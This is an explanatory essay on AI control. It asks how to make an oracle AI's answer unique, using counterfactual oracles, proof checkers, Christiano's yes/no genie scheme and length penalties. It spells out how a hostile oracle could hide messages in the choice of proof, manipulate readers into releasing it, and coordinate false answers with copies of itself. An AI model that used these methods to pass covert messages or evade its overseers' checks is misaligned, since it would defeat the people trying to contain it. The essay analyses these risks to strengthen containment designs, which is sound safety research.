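# Making an oracle AI's answer unique: short proofs, length-based measures and truncated answers

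## Why might a counterfactual oracle have several equally good answers?

An oracle AI is an AI system that is only allowed to answer questions. It cannot move money, run programs or write to anyone on its own, so it looks easier to contain than a system that can. But people act on its answers, so an oracle with a goal of its own could pursue that goal by persuading or misleading readers, or by giving answers that set off events it prefers.

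One group of proposals tries to take that choice away from an oracle built to answer correctly, by leaving each question with exactly one acceptable answer. Some accept only the shortest proof of a theorem. Others limit how far the oracle may depart from a probability distribution fixed in advance, cut the answer to its first few symbols, or restrict the permitted answers at random. The proposals appeared mostly in forum posts and comments between 2010 and 2024, often in a few sentences. Several address a gap in a better-known design, the counterfactual oracle.

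### The counterfactual oracle

The design comes from Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which starts from a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises its reward and can choose among many outputs. At least one of these outputs, e, would eventually lead people to release the oracle, whether through trickery, bribery, blackmail or some subtler chain of events. Release brings the highest possible reward, so the oracle outputs e. Armstrong and O'Rourke do not claim that real systems will be like this. They reason that a design that is safe against such an oracle will also be safe against weaker ones.

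Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to manipulate readers, but also its motive to be right, since it would not be penalized for a wrong answer. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by using a rare random event.

1. The operators ask about F, a quantity that they can measure later without the oracle's help, such as a company's share price in three months.
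2. The oracle outputs a number o.
3. A random draw decides whether an erasure event, written E, occurs. Its probability is small.
4. If E occurs, nobody sees o. An automated system waits until the value of F is known, compares it with o, and pays the oracle a score S(F, o) for accuracy.
5. If E does not occur, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read o.

The reward is therefore R = I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure event E occurs and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is P(E) times the expected score given E. P(E) is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The oracle should pick the number that scores highest in worlds where nobody reads it. Output e no longer has an advantage, because the reward is 0 in worlds where people read it.

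The score has to reward honesty, and for this Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when the forecaster states its true expectation. Any strictly convex, differentiable function g supplies one:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o).

The formula works because a strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except where they touch. If μ is the expected value of F, the expected score is g(o) + (μ − o) · g′(o), which is the height at μ of the tangent to g at o. The expected score is therefore below g(μ) unless o = μ. With g(o) = o², the formula becomes F² − (F − o)², which is the squared-error penalty plus a term that the oracle cannot affect.

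The best answer is thus E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast, and there is only one such number. (The enforcement is gentle, though. Under the squared-error version, shifting the forecast by a small amount δ costs the oracle only P(E) · δ² in expectation, so the tenth decimal place is almost free.)

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a counterfactual oracle on a toy problem, in which a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i. If the public saw it, the company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the network's prediction, so a company due to earn 6, with a published forecast of 6, earned 7.8. The network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased before anyone saw it. Its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the published ones, because it was predicting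 what the companies would earn if nobody saw the forecast. This is a drawback of the design, and a serious one for some questions.

The argument also requires each episode to consist of one question, one answer and one reward, with the oracle optimizing only for that reward. An oracle that also optimized for later rewards could use an unrewarded but widely read answer to secure them. The design assumes that training can produce a system with such a narrow goal, which is uncertain.

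### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the oracle's possible answers without changing its goals. The oracle must choose from a list L that the operators have written and believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For more general answers, the operators might estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and permit only messages shorter than that.

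People always read this oracle's output, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards. If L is a list of companies and the question is which share will do best next week, the reward could be (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is the final rank of the one the oracle chose. The oracle earns 1 for choosing the best performer and 0 for choosing the worst. Its answer may well move the market, so the design suits questions where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best.

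The episodes must stay separate here too, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, and have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second. If they can only judge the two halves together, each oracle can contribute half of a dangerous message, because two messages that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

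The low-bandwidth design limits the oracle's influence to the logarithm of the length of its list of allowed answers. The counterfactual design has no such limit, and Armstrong and O'Rourke present this as an advantage because the oracle can output any amount of data. Their claim is reasonable for the forecasts they have in mind, where a single answer maximizes the reward.

### Predictions that make themselves true

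A forecasting question can have several right answers if people read the oracle's forecast. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices rise, while a predicted fall makes people sell and lowers prices. Either forecast turns out accurate, so rewarding accuracy does not determine which one the oracle gives.

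Let f(p) be the outcome that follows when the public reads the forecast p. A forecast is self-confirming when f(p) = p, and the number of solutions depends on how people react. In the toy example above, a company that would otherwise earn 6 has f(p) = 4.2 + 0.6p, so the only self-confirming forecast is 10.5. The stock market in Rubi and Johannes's example has at least two solutions, so an oracle that can choose between them can choose what happens to the market.

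If the erasure event occurs, nobody reads p, so the outcome doesn't depend on p. This makes f a constant, so the equation has only one solution, however the public would have reacted to p.

A counterfactual oracle that forecasts a measurable quantity has one best answer, provided that its forecast stays hidden in every relevant sense. Rubi and Johannes describe two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own forecast, but knows that people will see the other's. Each therefore forecasts a world that the other has influenced, and the pair can still settle on a self-confirming value. A single operator can cause the same problem by asking a question again after an erasure, which is natural because the question is still unanswered. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the first oracle could foresee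 the second one's published answer and forecast the world that answer creates.

### Proofs that tie

None of this helps with questions whose answers are objects to construct. A mathematical theorem, if it has a proof at all, has many.

A formal proof is written in a precise language, and each step is an axiom, a definition or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier steps. A proof checker is a small, trusted program that accepts such a proof exactly when every step is legitimate and the last one is the stated theorem. Checking requires no mathematical insight and does not depend on where the proof came from. Lean is currently the best-known language of this kind. In one Lean proof that OpenAI displayed on an older page about formal mathematics, a model had to show that some real number x satisfies f(x) ≠ ax + b. The model chose zero, and a tactic, which is a command that fills in routine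 steps, completed the proof. Existence claims often have more than one witness, meaning an object that satisfies the claim, and each witness gives a different valid proof.

An automated checker seems an ideal judge for a counterfactual oracle because it can score a hidden answer without human help. Giammona proposed using one in the comments on Armstrong's *Contest: $1,000 for good questions to ask to an Oracle AI* (2019), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Most entries for the counterfactual oracle asked for forecasts, such as next month's newspaper articles or the course of a political debate. Giammona's asked for a proof of an important theorem, perhaps one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize), in a format that a theorem prover can read. The loss would be 0 if the prover validated the proof and 1 if it did not.

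Giammona noted that people might not understand the proof and that the oracle might exploit a bug in the prover, and suggested using several provers to guard against the second problem. A third weakness, which the entry does not mention, is that all valid proofs earn the same expected reward. If we turn the loss into a reward and let V(o) be 1 when the checker accepts o and 0 otherwise, the oracle receives I_E · V(o). Its expected reward is then P(E) for every valid proof and zero for everything else. The erasure event does not separate valid proofs, because whether a text proves a theorem does not depend on who reads it.

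Shakhova's entry, *Submission*, describes a more unusual setup in which the oracle also has several equally good answers if more than one text is correct. The question calls for a text of n bits. The operators can recognise a correct answer but fear that some n-bit texts would persuade them to release the oracle, so in the erasure case they generate an n-bit text at random and check it. The oracle earns its reward only if the random text is correct and the oracle had predicted that text. Let p be the chance that a random text leads to the oracle's release, which would bring full reward regardless of what it predicted. In the erasure case, a correct prediction has expected reward 1/2ⁿ + p, while an incorrect one, or one designed to win release, has only p.

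In theory, this removes the incentive to output a persuasive text, but the margin is only about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for a text of 100 bits. An ideal reward-maximiser would notice a difference that small, but a trained system might not. Also, if M different texts answer the question correctly, each has the same expected reward of 1/2ⁿ + p. Shakhova worried about wrong texts that the operators would mark as right, but the M correct texts would tie even if the operators never made that mistake.

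When several proofs earn the same reward, an oracle that cares only about its reward in the current episode has no reason to prefer or avoid one with a message hidden in it. Something else has to break the tie, perhaps an accident of training or a faint interest in what happens after the episode. Even a very weak interest is enough to decide the choice, because the oracle gives up no reward by acting on it, as it would if there were a single best answer. Rubi and Johannes consider a similar oracle that looks only at the current question unless two answers are equally good, and then favours the one that helps with other questions. They think it is unlikely to arise. That may be right for forecasts, where exact ties are rare, but when a proof checker judges the answers, all valid ones tie exactly, so the safety of the design depends on how the oracle behaves when it is indifferent.

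### How much a choice of proof can carry

A choice among N correct answers can carry up to log₂ N bits of information, because N distinguishable answers can stand for N different messages. A reader who knows the code can then recover the message from the oracle's answer.

A formal proof can be written in many equally valid ways. A proof of "A and B" can establish A first or B first, and that choice carries one bit. A variable can have one name or another, and a small lemma can be stated separately or included in the main argument. If a proof contains 200 independent choices with two options each, it has 2²⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, and the choice among them carries 200 bits. That is enough for a message of about 42 letters without spaces, and is forty times the 5 bits that Armstrong and O'Rourke's imagined operators were willing to trust.

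Two hundred bits is a realistic figure. Fifty lemmas that do not depend on one another can appear in 50! different orders, so their order alone can carry about 214 bits. A name of eight lower-case letters can carry nearly 38 bits if the oracle may choose it freely, so six such names can carry more than two hundred. Anyone can also lengthen a valid proof by inserting true statements that the argument never uses, so the number of valid proofs is unlimited unless the operators cap the length.

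Multiplying the apparent options together can greatly overstate N, the number of distinct texts that the checker would accept, because choices often constrain one another. For example, a lemma has to come before the step that uses it, and a name must stay the same throughout. Also, log₂ N measures only how many bits the oracle could convey through its choice of text. To influence an ordinary reader, the oracle would have to put its message in a form that the reader takes in, such as suggestive names or an argument that steers the reader towards some further project. An accomplice who already knows the code, or another AI system, could read the message from the order of the lemmas.

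One participant in the 2019 contest suggested having an oracle solve mathematical problems and selling the solutions, on the assumption that a correct proof in a formal language contains no hidden messages. Armstrong replied that this is ["never something safe to assume"](#). He said he could easily hide messages in valid proofs himself by adding extra lemmas and steps, and that people would find it hard to tell which steps were superfluous, especially if he had also reworked the main line of the argument. Another participant in the thread noted that the proofs only a very advanced AI could find might be very long, asked how many of the decisions in such a proof are arbitrary, and guessed that each arbitrary one would leak a few bits.

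The same discussion produced two remedies that still let the oracle choose among valid proofs. One was to train a detector on proofs in which researchers had planted messages. Its proponent conceded that it would catch only messages resembling the planted ones. The other was to run several oracles that cannot communicate and to show people a proof only if all the outputs agree. A critic objected that dishonest oracles might also agree, if there is one most profitable way to lie. A more basic problem is that honest oracles choosing freely among the 2²⁰⁰ valid proofs counted above would almost never produce the same one, so the comparison would reject nearly every proof. It becomes useful only once one proof has been singled out as the right one to give, and another participant suggested the shortest.

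### OpenAI's manuscripts

In 2019 a machine that could settle open problems and write out the proofs was hypothetical. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased internal model, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the release itself shows that the same result can have more than one proof.

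Readers of the OpenAI model's proofs are in a similar position to readers of a counterfactual oracle's answers. They receive long arguments from a system they cannot run themselves, and the system determines which of the possible arguments they see. The model is not a counterfactual oracle, however, and nobody has reported a hidden message in its output. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. With access, they could also ask for a second proof of the same theorem and see how much it differs from the first.

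About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October collection have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure at the end of November. OpenAI's smaller August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, ran to 249 pages and had a Lean certificate for every result, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

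The rest depends on human readers, and errors surfaced quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, after a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. All three came from a cluster without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. The company revised fourteen more. Even specialists find the manuscripts hard to read. Infobae quotes one mathematician who dismissed some of them as AI slop, and another whose colleague could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. Readers who struggle to follow an argument will find it hard to notice that a lemma is unnecessary.

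The proofs have since grown longer. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium Prize problem. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the model had one free choice between two options on each page, it could encode a message of more than 240 letters in the proof.

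Hindustan Times also describes a problem with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September with a Lean formalisation. Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, and his team found that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hansen believes that the code does contain a genuine solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. In that case, the checker passed one proof while mathematicians have been reading the other. Any scheme that relies on a checker to limit what an oracle can convey would have to rule this out, because restricting the text that the checker accepts does not restrict a different text that people read instead.

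## Can a proof be extracted through yes-or-no answers?

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), Paul Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano, described a way to get a proof out of a hostile AI without reading anything it writes, so that a message hidden in its text does no harm. The AI's text goes to a filter, which passes on only "yes" or "no", and the operators rebuild a proof from a long series of these replies.

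### The genie and the filter

Christiano presents the scheme as a story about a genie in a bottle. The genie is far more intelligent than all human scientists and wants to destroy civilisation. Its owner can destroy it or release it into another world, from which it can never reach ours. The genie cares more about which of these happens than about anything else, including harming people. The owner can also summon as many new genies as the scheme needs.

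In the first version he considers, the filter lets through any valid proof and blocks everything else. He rejects it because a valid proof can also contain a threat or a trick. In the second version, the filter reports only whether the genie submitted a valid proof. The genie could still signal through the timing of its submission, so the filter accepts texts for a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports at the end.

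Anyone who can find out whether a problem has a solution that meets extra conditions can use the answers to find a solution, adding one condition at a time. Proofs here are strings of 0s and 1s, and each question goes to a new genie.

1. The owner asks for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the filter replies "yes".
2. The owner asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0 and, if the reply is "no", for one beginning with 1.
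3. The owner adds a 0 to the beginning found so far and asks again, changing the 0 to a 1 if the reply is "no". This continues until the string is complete.

Each genie must give the filter a complete proof to get a "yes", but the owner never sees the proof. After each reply, the owner releases the genie if the filter said "yes" and destroys it if the filter said "no".

If the owner always tries 0 before 1, the result is the first proof in shortest-first order that the genies can find. Shortest-first order sorts strings by length and puts strings of equal length in dictionary order. (The sample run in Christiano's post asks about 101 before 100, which could produce a different proof. Any order will do for making the answer unique, provided that the owner fixes it in advance.)

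Suppose that a theorem has exactly three valid proofs, 0110, 1001 and 10110, and that every genie can find all three. An honest run takes ten queries.

| Query | Proof requested | Proofs the genie could submit | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length 1 | None | No |
| 2 | Length 2 | None | No |
| 3 | Length 3 | None | No |
| 4 | Length 4 | 0110 or 1001 | Yes |
| 5 | Length 4, beginning 0 | 0110 | Yes |
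| 6 | Length 4, beginning 00 | None | No |
| 7 | Length 4, beginning 01 | 0110 | Yes |
| 8 | Length 4, beginning 010 | None | No |
| 9 | Length 4, beginning 011 | 0110 | Yes |
| 10 | Length 4, beginning 0110 | 0110 | Yes |

The genie that answers query 4 can choose between two equally good proofs, as a counterfactual oracle could. But its choice makes no difference, because the owner sees "yes" either way.

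Queries 7 and 9 are unnecessary if every genie is honest and equally capable. Query 5 shows that a proof begins with 0 and query 6 rules out 00, so the proof must begin with 01. The two queries are still useful as a check, since a "no" to both 00 and 01 would show that some genie had failed to submit a proof that existed. The owner can also run the finished string through the proof checker, so that people read exactly the text that the checker accepted.

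The result is only the shortest proof that the genies can *find*. Christiano assumes that they are clever but not omniscient, and he doubts that they could find the shortest proof of a hard theorem, let alone prove that no shorter one exists. If no genie in the example could find either of the four-bit proofs, the owner would get 10110. The answer would then depend on the genies' abilities, but not on their wishes. Christiano concedes that it is "extremely subtle" to say precisely what it means for them to have no influence.

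### Counting the queries

A 1,000-bit proof is only about 125 characters long. Finding its length by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on takes 1,000 queries. Finding its contents takes one query for each 0 and two for each 1, or 1,500 if the two are equally common. The total is then 2,500, and it can't exceed 3,000. Leaving out the unnecessary queries reduces it to 2,000, which matches commenter jimrandomh's count of 2n queries for an n-bit proof.

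The owner can find the length much faster by asking for a proof of *at most* a certain length. Doubling the limit from 1 to 1,024 takes 11 queries and shows that the shortest proof has between 513 and 1,024 bits. Repeatedly halving that range takes another nine. Finding the length therefore takes 20 queries instead of 1,000, and extracting the whole proof takes 1,020.

| Method for a 1,000-bit proof | Queries for length | Queries for contents | Total | Time at ten minutes each |
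|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try each length in turn | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 14 days |
| Double the limit, then halve the range | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 7 days |

These totals leave out the unnecessary queries. Either method is far quicker than running the checker on every possible string, which for 1,000 bits could take up to about 10³⁰¹ tests.

For long proofs, reading out the contents takes almost all the time. A one-megabyte proof has 8 million bits, so reading it out one bit at a time would take about 150 years. The owner could ask different genies several length questions at once, but each question about the contents depends on the previous answer. Christiano mentions a variant that uses random constraints and needs only about 80 queries for a proof of a trillion bits, although its last step lets a whole message through the filter.

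### How a false "no" steers the result

A genie must give the filter a valid proof to get a "yes", but it can always get a "no" by submitting nothing. The owner can't tell whether it failed to find a proof or refused to give one. A commenter called apophenia pointed out that this lets the genie communicate through the bits it chooses.

In the toy example, a single refusal can change the outcome. If the genie in query 5 withholds 0110, the owner concludes that no four-bit proof begins with 0 and then finds 1001. If the genie in query 4 withholds both four-bit proofs, the owner moves on to length 5 and finds 10110. The checker accepts all three proofs, and the owner cannot tell from the record whether a reply was false.

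Longer messages take more refusals. Suppose a 1,000-bit proof contains 200 free choices, each of which sets one bit without affecting the length or the other choices. An honest run sets all 200 bits to 0, because the owner tries 0 first. To write a message in these bits, the genies need one false "no" for every 1 in the message, or about 100 if its 0s and 1s are equally common. The genies would then regain all 200 bits of influence that the scheme was meant to remove.

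A more efficient search for the length lets the genies steer the owner this way with fewer refusals. Suppose valid proofs exist at every length from 1,000 bits upwards, and the genies want the owner to receive one of 5,000 bits. If the owner tries each length in turn, the genies have to refuse 4,000 times. If the owner doubles and halves a limit instead, a single refusal rules out a whole range of lengths, and about two dozen refusals are always enough.

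### What makes a genie answer honestly

The safety of the scheme therefore depends on each genie submitting a proof whenever it can. Let Δ be the amount by which a genie prefers release to destruction, and B the benefit it expects from steering the result. A genie that has found a suitable proof will submit it if Δ is greater than B. This improves on the counterfactual oracle, which could choose among valid proofs without losing anything, because a genie must give up its release to steer the result.

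Genies that receive impossible requests, five of the ten in the toy example, face destruction whatever they do. This may seem unfair, and one commenter worried that such genies might go on strike. Christiano replied that a genie without a proof cannot affect the reply. The reward only has to influence genies that could say "yes".

For a real AI, he replaces release and destruction with two buttons. The AI wants people to press the reward button before the punishment button. After the filter replies, the operators shut the AI down and press whichever button it has earned. They can easily promise to do this because there are only two possible replies and they are content to act on either.

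He thought the main danger was that an AI would accept punishment because it expected a later AI, which it had helped to escape, to press its reward button many times. One remedy is to make the AI care only about which button somebody presses *first*. The other is to destroy all information about what the AI wanted, so that no later AI could reward it, but he considered this impractical. In the comments he gave more examples of suitable goals, such as producing one paperclip as soon as possible. An AI with such a goal gains little from influencing the distant future.

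He thought it much easier to build an AI with this kind of goal than to build one that shares human values. Several commenters disagreed. DanArmak argued that an AI able to improve itself would have to keep its goal intact through every change, and that a superintelligent AI might find a loophole in the definition of "pressing a button".

### Objections to the scheme

Some commenters doubted that the filter could be trusted to read texts written by something much cleverer than its designers. One cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any sufficiently strong, consistent formal system leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Others answered that this limits programs that search for proofs, whereas a checker only has to verify the proof it is given. Programming errors are a better reason for concern. jsteinhardt estimated that good software has one error per 10,000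 lines of code, correcting an earlier figure of one per million. A checker can be much shorter than 10,000 lines, but thousands of hostile genies would be looking for any error in it.

Vladimir Nesov objected that splitting the question adds no security, because if the genie already has a reason to be honest, the owner could ask it in plain English for the shortest proof it can find. Christiano answered that the owner cannot tell whether a proof is the shortest the genie could have found, and so cannot punish a lie about it. With separate queries, the owner never needs to detect a lie, because a genie that withholds a proof automatically loses its release.

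This is a good answer if each genie acts for itself. Nesov also argued that they need not, and that the owner should think of them as making one joint decision. If they act together, they can return the same proof that a single genie would have chosen, and the queries only make them accept a loss to do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that genies might manage this without communicating. He appealed to timeless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Genies that know they are in similar situations could each work out the same plan. jsteinhardt suggested a possible plan, in which each genie replies "no" to everything except the first proof, in dictionary order, that contains a particular harmful message.

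The genies would not even need the same goals. nshepperd imagined one that wants paperclips, one that wants staples and one that wants buckets. Together they could steer the owner towards a proof that leads people to build a free AI, which would then produce some of each. Each genie would get less than if it ruled the world alone, but perhaps enough to outweigh the punishment. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme if B could exceed Δ, but said he was assuming goals for which it could not.

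jimrandomh defended him with a stricter version of that assumption. Suppose that each genie puts avoiding punishment ahead of everything else and considers other benefits only when its chances of punishment are equal. No value of B is then large enough, and two genies that both answer honestly are better off than two that both sacrifice themselves. jimrandomh doubted that real systems would have such preferences, however, or that they would reason about punishment as people expect. An AI that took over the world might find some way to undo its punishment.

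About two years later, Wei Dai asked whether the genies might commit to a plan before any of them knew whether it would have to make a sacrifice. Suppose there are N queries, the plan requires k false replies, and every genie gains B if the plan succeeds. A genie that already knows it must refuse loses Δ, but one that doesn't yet know its question expects to lose only kΔ/N. The plan is attractive in advance whenever B is greater than this expected loss. In the 1,000-bit example, with 100 false replies among 2,500 queries, B only has to be more than Δ/25.

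The genies would also have to keep to the plan after learning their questions. A genie that considers only the consequences of its own choice would then abandon it and take its release, while one that follows the policy it would have chosen beforehand would stick with the plan. The scheme gives the owner no way to tell which kind of genie they have.

Christiano replied to Dai that the scheme doesn't work, and added a note to the post saying so. An earlier note explains part of the difficulty. His argument resembled the case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor has already rewarded people who would leave one box behind. He thought taking both was a mistake, so he couldn't assume a rational AI would always follow that kind of reasoning. An AI might even refuse to press its own reward button because it suspected that it was in a simulation and that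 the real button would get pressed only if the simulated AI held back.

By 2019 Christiano had a more general objection to such arguments. In the discussion of an entry to *Contest*, he wrote that he wanted an argument that training will actually select a model with the desired property, not an inference about its behavior from what would earn it the most reward. The 2010 scheme offers only such an inference. In the same discussion, an entrant called evhub explained that an argument about training is hard to make because a system that cares only about its own reward and one that cares equally about rewards to its copies could look almost identical in tests. A genie that cared equally about its copies' rewards would be willing to sacrifice itself for the other genies.

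### A long answer from many short ones

A 2019 contest entry by the user sandfort also builds a long answer from small pieces, but each piece comes from a low-bandwidth oracle with a list L of permitted answers and a reward R. Judging the results of an answer may be slow and expensive, so the entry adds an erasure event to avoid most of this work.

If there is no erasure, people read the oracle's answer o and the oracle receives no score. If there is an erasure, they draw an answer l at random from L, follow it and measure R(l). The oracle's reward is then

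R′(o) = R(l) if o = l, and −∞ otherwise.

The infinite penalty makes this rule useless. If L contains m answers, the random draw matches the oracle's choice with probability 1/m. Let r(o) be the expected value of R when people follow answer o. The expected reward after an erasure is

r(o)/m + (1 − 1/m) · (−∞) = −∞

for every o, provided that the list has at least two answers. The best answer therefore ties with the worst, and the oracle has no reason to prefer either.

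Replacing −∞ with a finite number c solves the problem. The expected reward becomes r(o)/m + (1 − 1/m) · c, in which the second term is the same for every answer, so the oracle does best by choosing the answer with the highest r(o). Zero works as well as any penalty. The draw must give every answer the same chance, though, because otherwise the oracle might favour an answer that is more likely to match. (Another of sandfort's entries, in which an oracle sends people a delayed message, also imposes an infinite penalty for a mismatch. It fails in the same way whenever the oracle has the slightest doubt about which message they would have wanted.)

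With the corrected rule, the operators can question a series of oracles and stop at the first erasure. If each oracle chooses among 32 answers, it provides 5 bits, so 200 oracles provide 1,000 bits. If the chance of an erasure is one in a thousand each time, the series finishes about 82% of the time without anyone having to score an answer.

sandfort's example is advice on building a better processor. If an erasure occurs, the operators build a processor from the advice they have so far, with the random answer in place of the hidden one, and measure its performance. Each oracle's reward therefore depends on how good the processor would be if the advice stopped there. This gives it no reason to supply the first half of a dangerous message for a later oracle to finish, which was the risk in the earlier example of a 10-bit answer divided between two oracles. It also gives the oracle no reason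 to suggest a change that will only pay off when combined with a later one, so the series may miss the best designs.

sandfort claimed that the full series of answers would be a much safer guide than an answer of the same length from one oracle. This again assumes that the oracles do not cooperate, and here they would have much less to lose. Suppose that one answer would improve the measured result by 0.1 compared with another. An oracle that gives the worse answer loses that 0.1 only if an erasure occurs and the random draw would have matched, so its expected loss is about 0.000003. A genie that withholds a proof loses its release for certain.

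The method is also badly suited to proofs. A checker can only verify a complete proof, so it would score the first 995 bits of a 1,000-bit proof the same as 995 bits of nonsense. Every oracle except the last would therefore receive the same expected reward whatever it answered. Christiano's genies avoid this problem because each gives the filter a complete proof, even though the owner learns only one bit from it.

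## How would a preference for short proofs single out one answer?

Christiano's scheme takes thousands of queries to rebuild the proof that comes first when proofs are listed from shortest to longest. A simpler idea is to ask a single oracle for the shortest proof and make every other answer unrewarding or unacceptable. Gurkenglas suggested this in three sentences in the discussion below *Contest*.

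### The 2019 exchange

Gurkenglas was replying to the entrant who wanted to sell an oracle's solutions to mathematical problems. The entrant's design compared proofs from several oracles. It also used one AI to check the proofs and another to look for hidden messages, each answering only 0 or 1.

Gurkenglas pointed out that an ordinary proof checker could do the first of these jobs. The oracles would also convey less if the operators asked for an answer closer to unique, such as the shortest proof of the theorem. The system would have to prove to the checker that its proof was the shortest, and no human would see that second proof, the minimality certificate.

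The reply in the thread was that this seemed "potentially promising" and deserved a proper analysis later, but no analysis followed there. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong awarded Gurkenglas $25 for a different idea, which was to use oracles to find out how predictable history was.

Another participant proposed ranking the possible paths in a fixed order and requiring the oracle to always take the lowest-ranked one available. They doubted that any ordering could rule out every way of encoding information, but hoped to make hidden messages too convoluted for people to extract.

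An ordering of complete proofs can single out one answer, because at most one proof can come first. But the ordering has to put shorter strings before longer ones, because in plain dictionary order there may be no first proof: 01 comes before 1, 001 comes before 01, and so on forever. An oracle that could keep padding a proof with harmless steps might produce a similar sequence. Shortest-first order avoids this problem because only finitely many strings are shorter than any given proof.

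Applying the rule to one step at a time also fails. An oracle that always took the lowest-ranked legitimate step might keep repeating the same axiom and never reach the theorem. It has to take the lowest-ranked step from which a sufficiently short proof is still possible, and finding which steps qualify is most of the work.

### Charging for length

The operators can give an oracle a reason to prefer short proofs by charging it for every bit. Giammona's entry had no such charge, so all valid proofs tied. Let ℓ(o) be the length of the answer o in bits, and let λ be a small positive number that the operators fix in advance. If the erasure event occurs, the oracle receives

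1 − λ · ℓ(o) if o is a valid proof, and
0 if o is invalid or the oracle stays silent.

If no erasure occurs, the reward is zero as before. The expected reward for a valid proof is therefore P(E) · (1 − λ · ℓ(o)). A valid proof that is k bits longer than another has an expected reward that is lower by P(E) · λ · k, so the shortest valid proof has a higher expected reward than any longer one.

The output o must also earn a higher reward than no answer, which it does only if λ · ℓ(o) is below 1. The table shows the reward after an erasure for each of the three valid proofs from the earlier example, 0110, 1001 and 10110.

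| Answer | Length | Reward if λ = 0.1 | Reward if λ = 0.22 | Reward if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.2 |
| 1001 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.2 |
| 10110 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Silence or an invalid proof | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.3 the oracle does best by saying nothing, even though it has three proofs available. The operators don't know in advance how long the shortest proof is, so they must set λ low enough for the longest proof they would accept. If that is one megabyte, or 8 million bits, λ must be below 1.25 × 10⁻⁷.

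Such a small penalty is a weak deterrent. If the chance of an erasure is one in a thousand, an oracle that adds 200 bits to its proof to carry a message loses about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ in expected reward. That is enough to deter an ideal reward-maximiser with no other goal, but an oracle that cares even slightly about what happens after the episode might accept the loss.

A reward of 1/ℓ(o) would remove the risk of silence, since it is always above zero. But the reward lost by adding one bit shrinks as the proof grows, from about one millionth at 1,000 bits to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ at 8 million. The expected loss is smaller still, because it is multiplied by the chance of an erasure.

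Under both rewards, an oracle that cannot find a short enough proof earns nothing whether it stays silent or submits an invalid text, so it has no reason to avoid submitting a text written to manipulate its readers. The operators therefore need to run the checker in every episode, including those without an erasure, and show people only valid proofs.

One contest entry dealt with invalid proofs through the reward instead, giving +1 for a correct proof, 0 if the oracle ran out of time and −∞ for a false proof. An oracle with this reward would stay silent rather than give a wrong answer. But if it sees any chance that faulty hardware will reject a correct proof, the infinite penalty makes it stay silent even when it has the right answer, as in sandfort's entries. The entry doesn't penalize length either.

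### Proofs of equal length

In the table, 0110 and 1001 earn the same reward for every value of λ. Ties like this are likely to be common in real proofs. A length penalty discourages unused lemmas and long names, but reordering the lemmas usually leaves the length unchanged. The oracle could still encode about 214 bits in the order of the fifty independent lemmas discussed earlier without lowering its reward.

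The operators can break these ties by adding shortest-first order to the reward. Let t(o) be the number that results from writing "0." in front of the proof and reading it as a binary fraction. For 0110 this is 0.375, and for 1001 it is 0.5625. The reward for a valid proof becomes

1 − λ · (ℓ(o) + t(o)).

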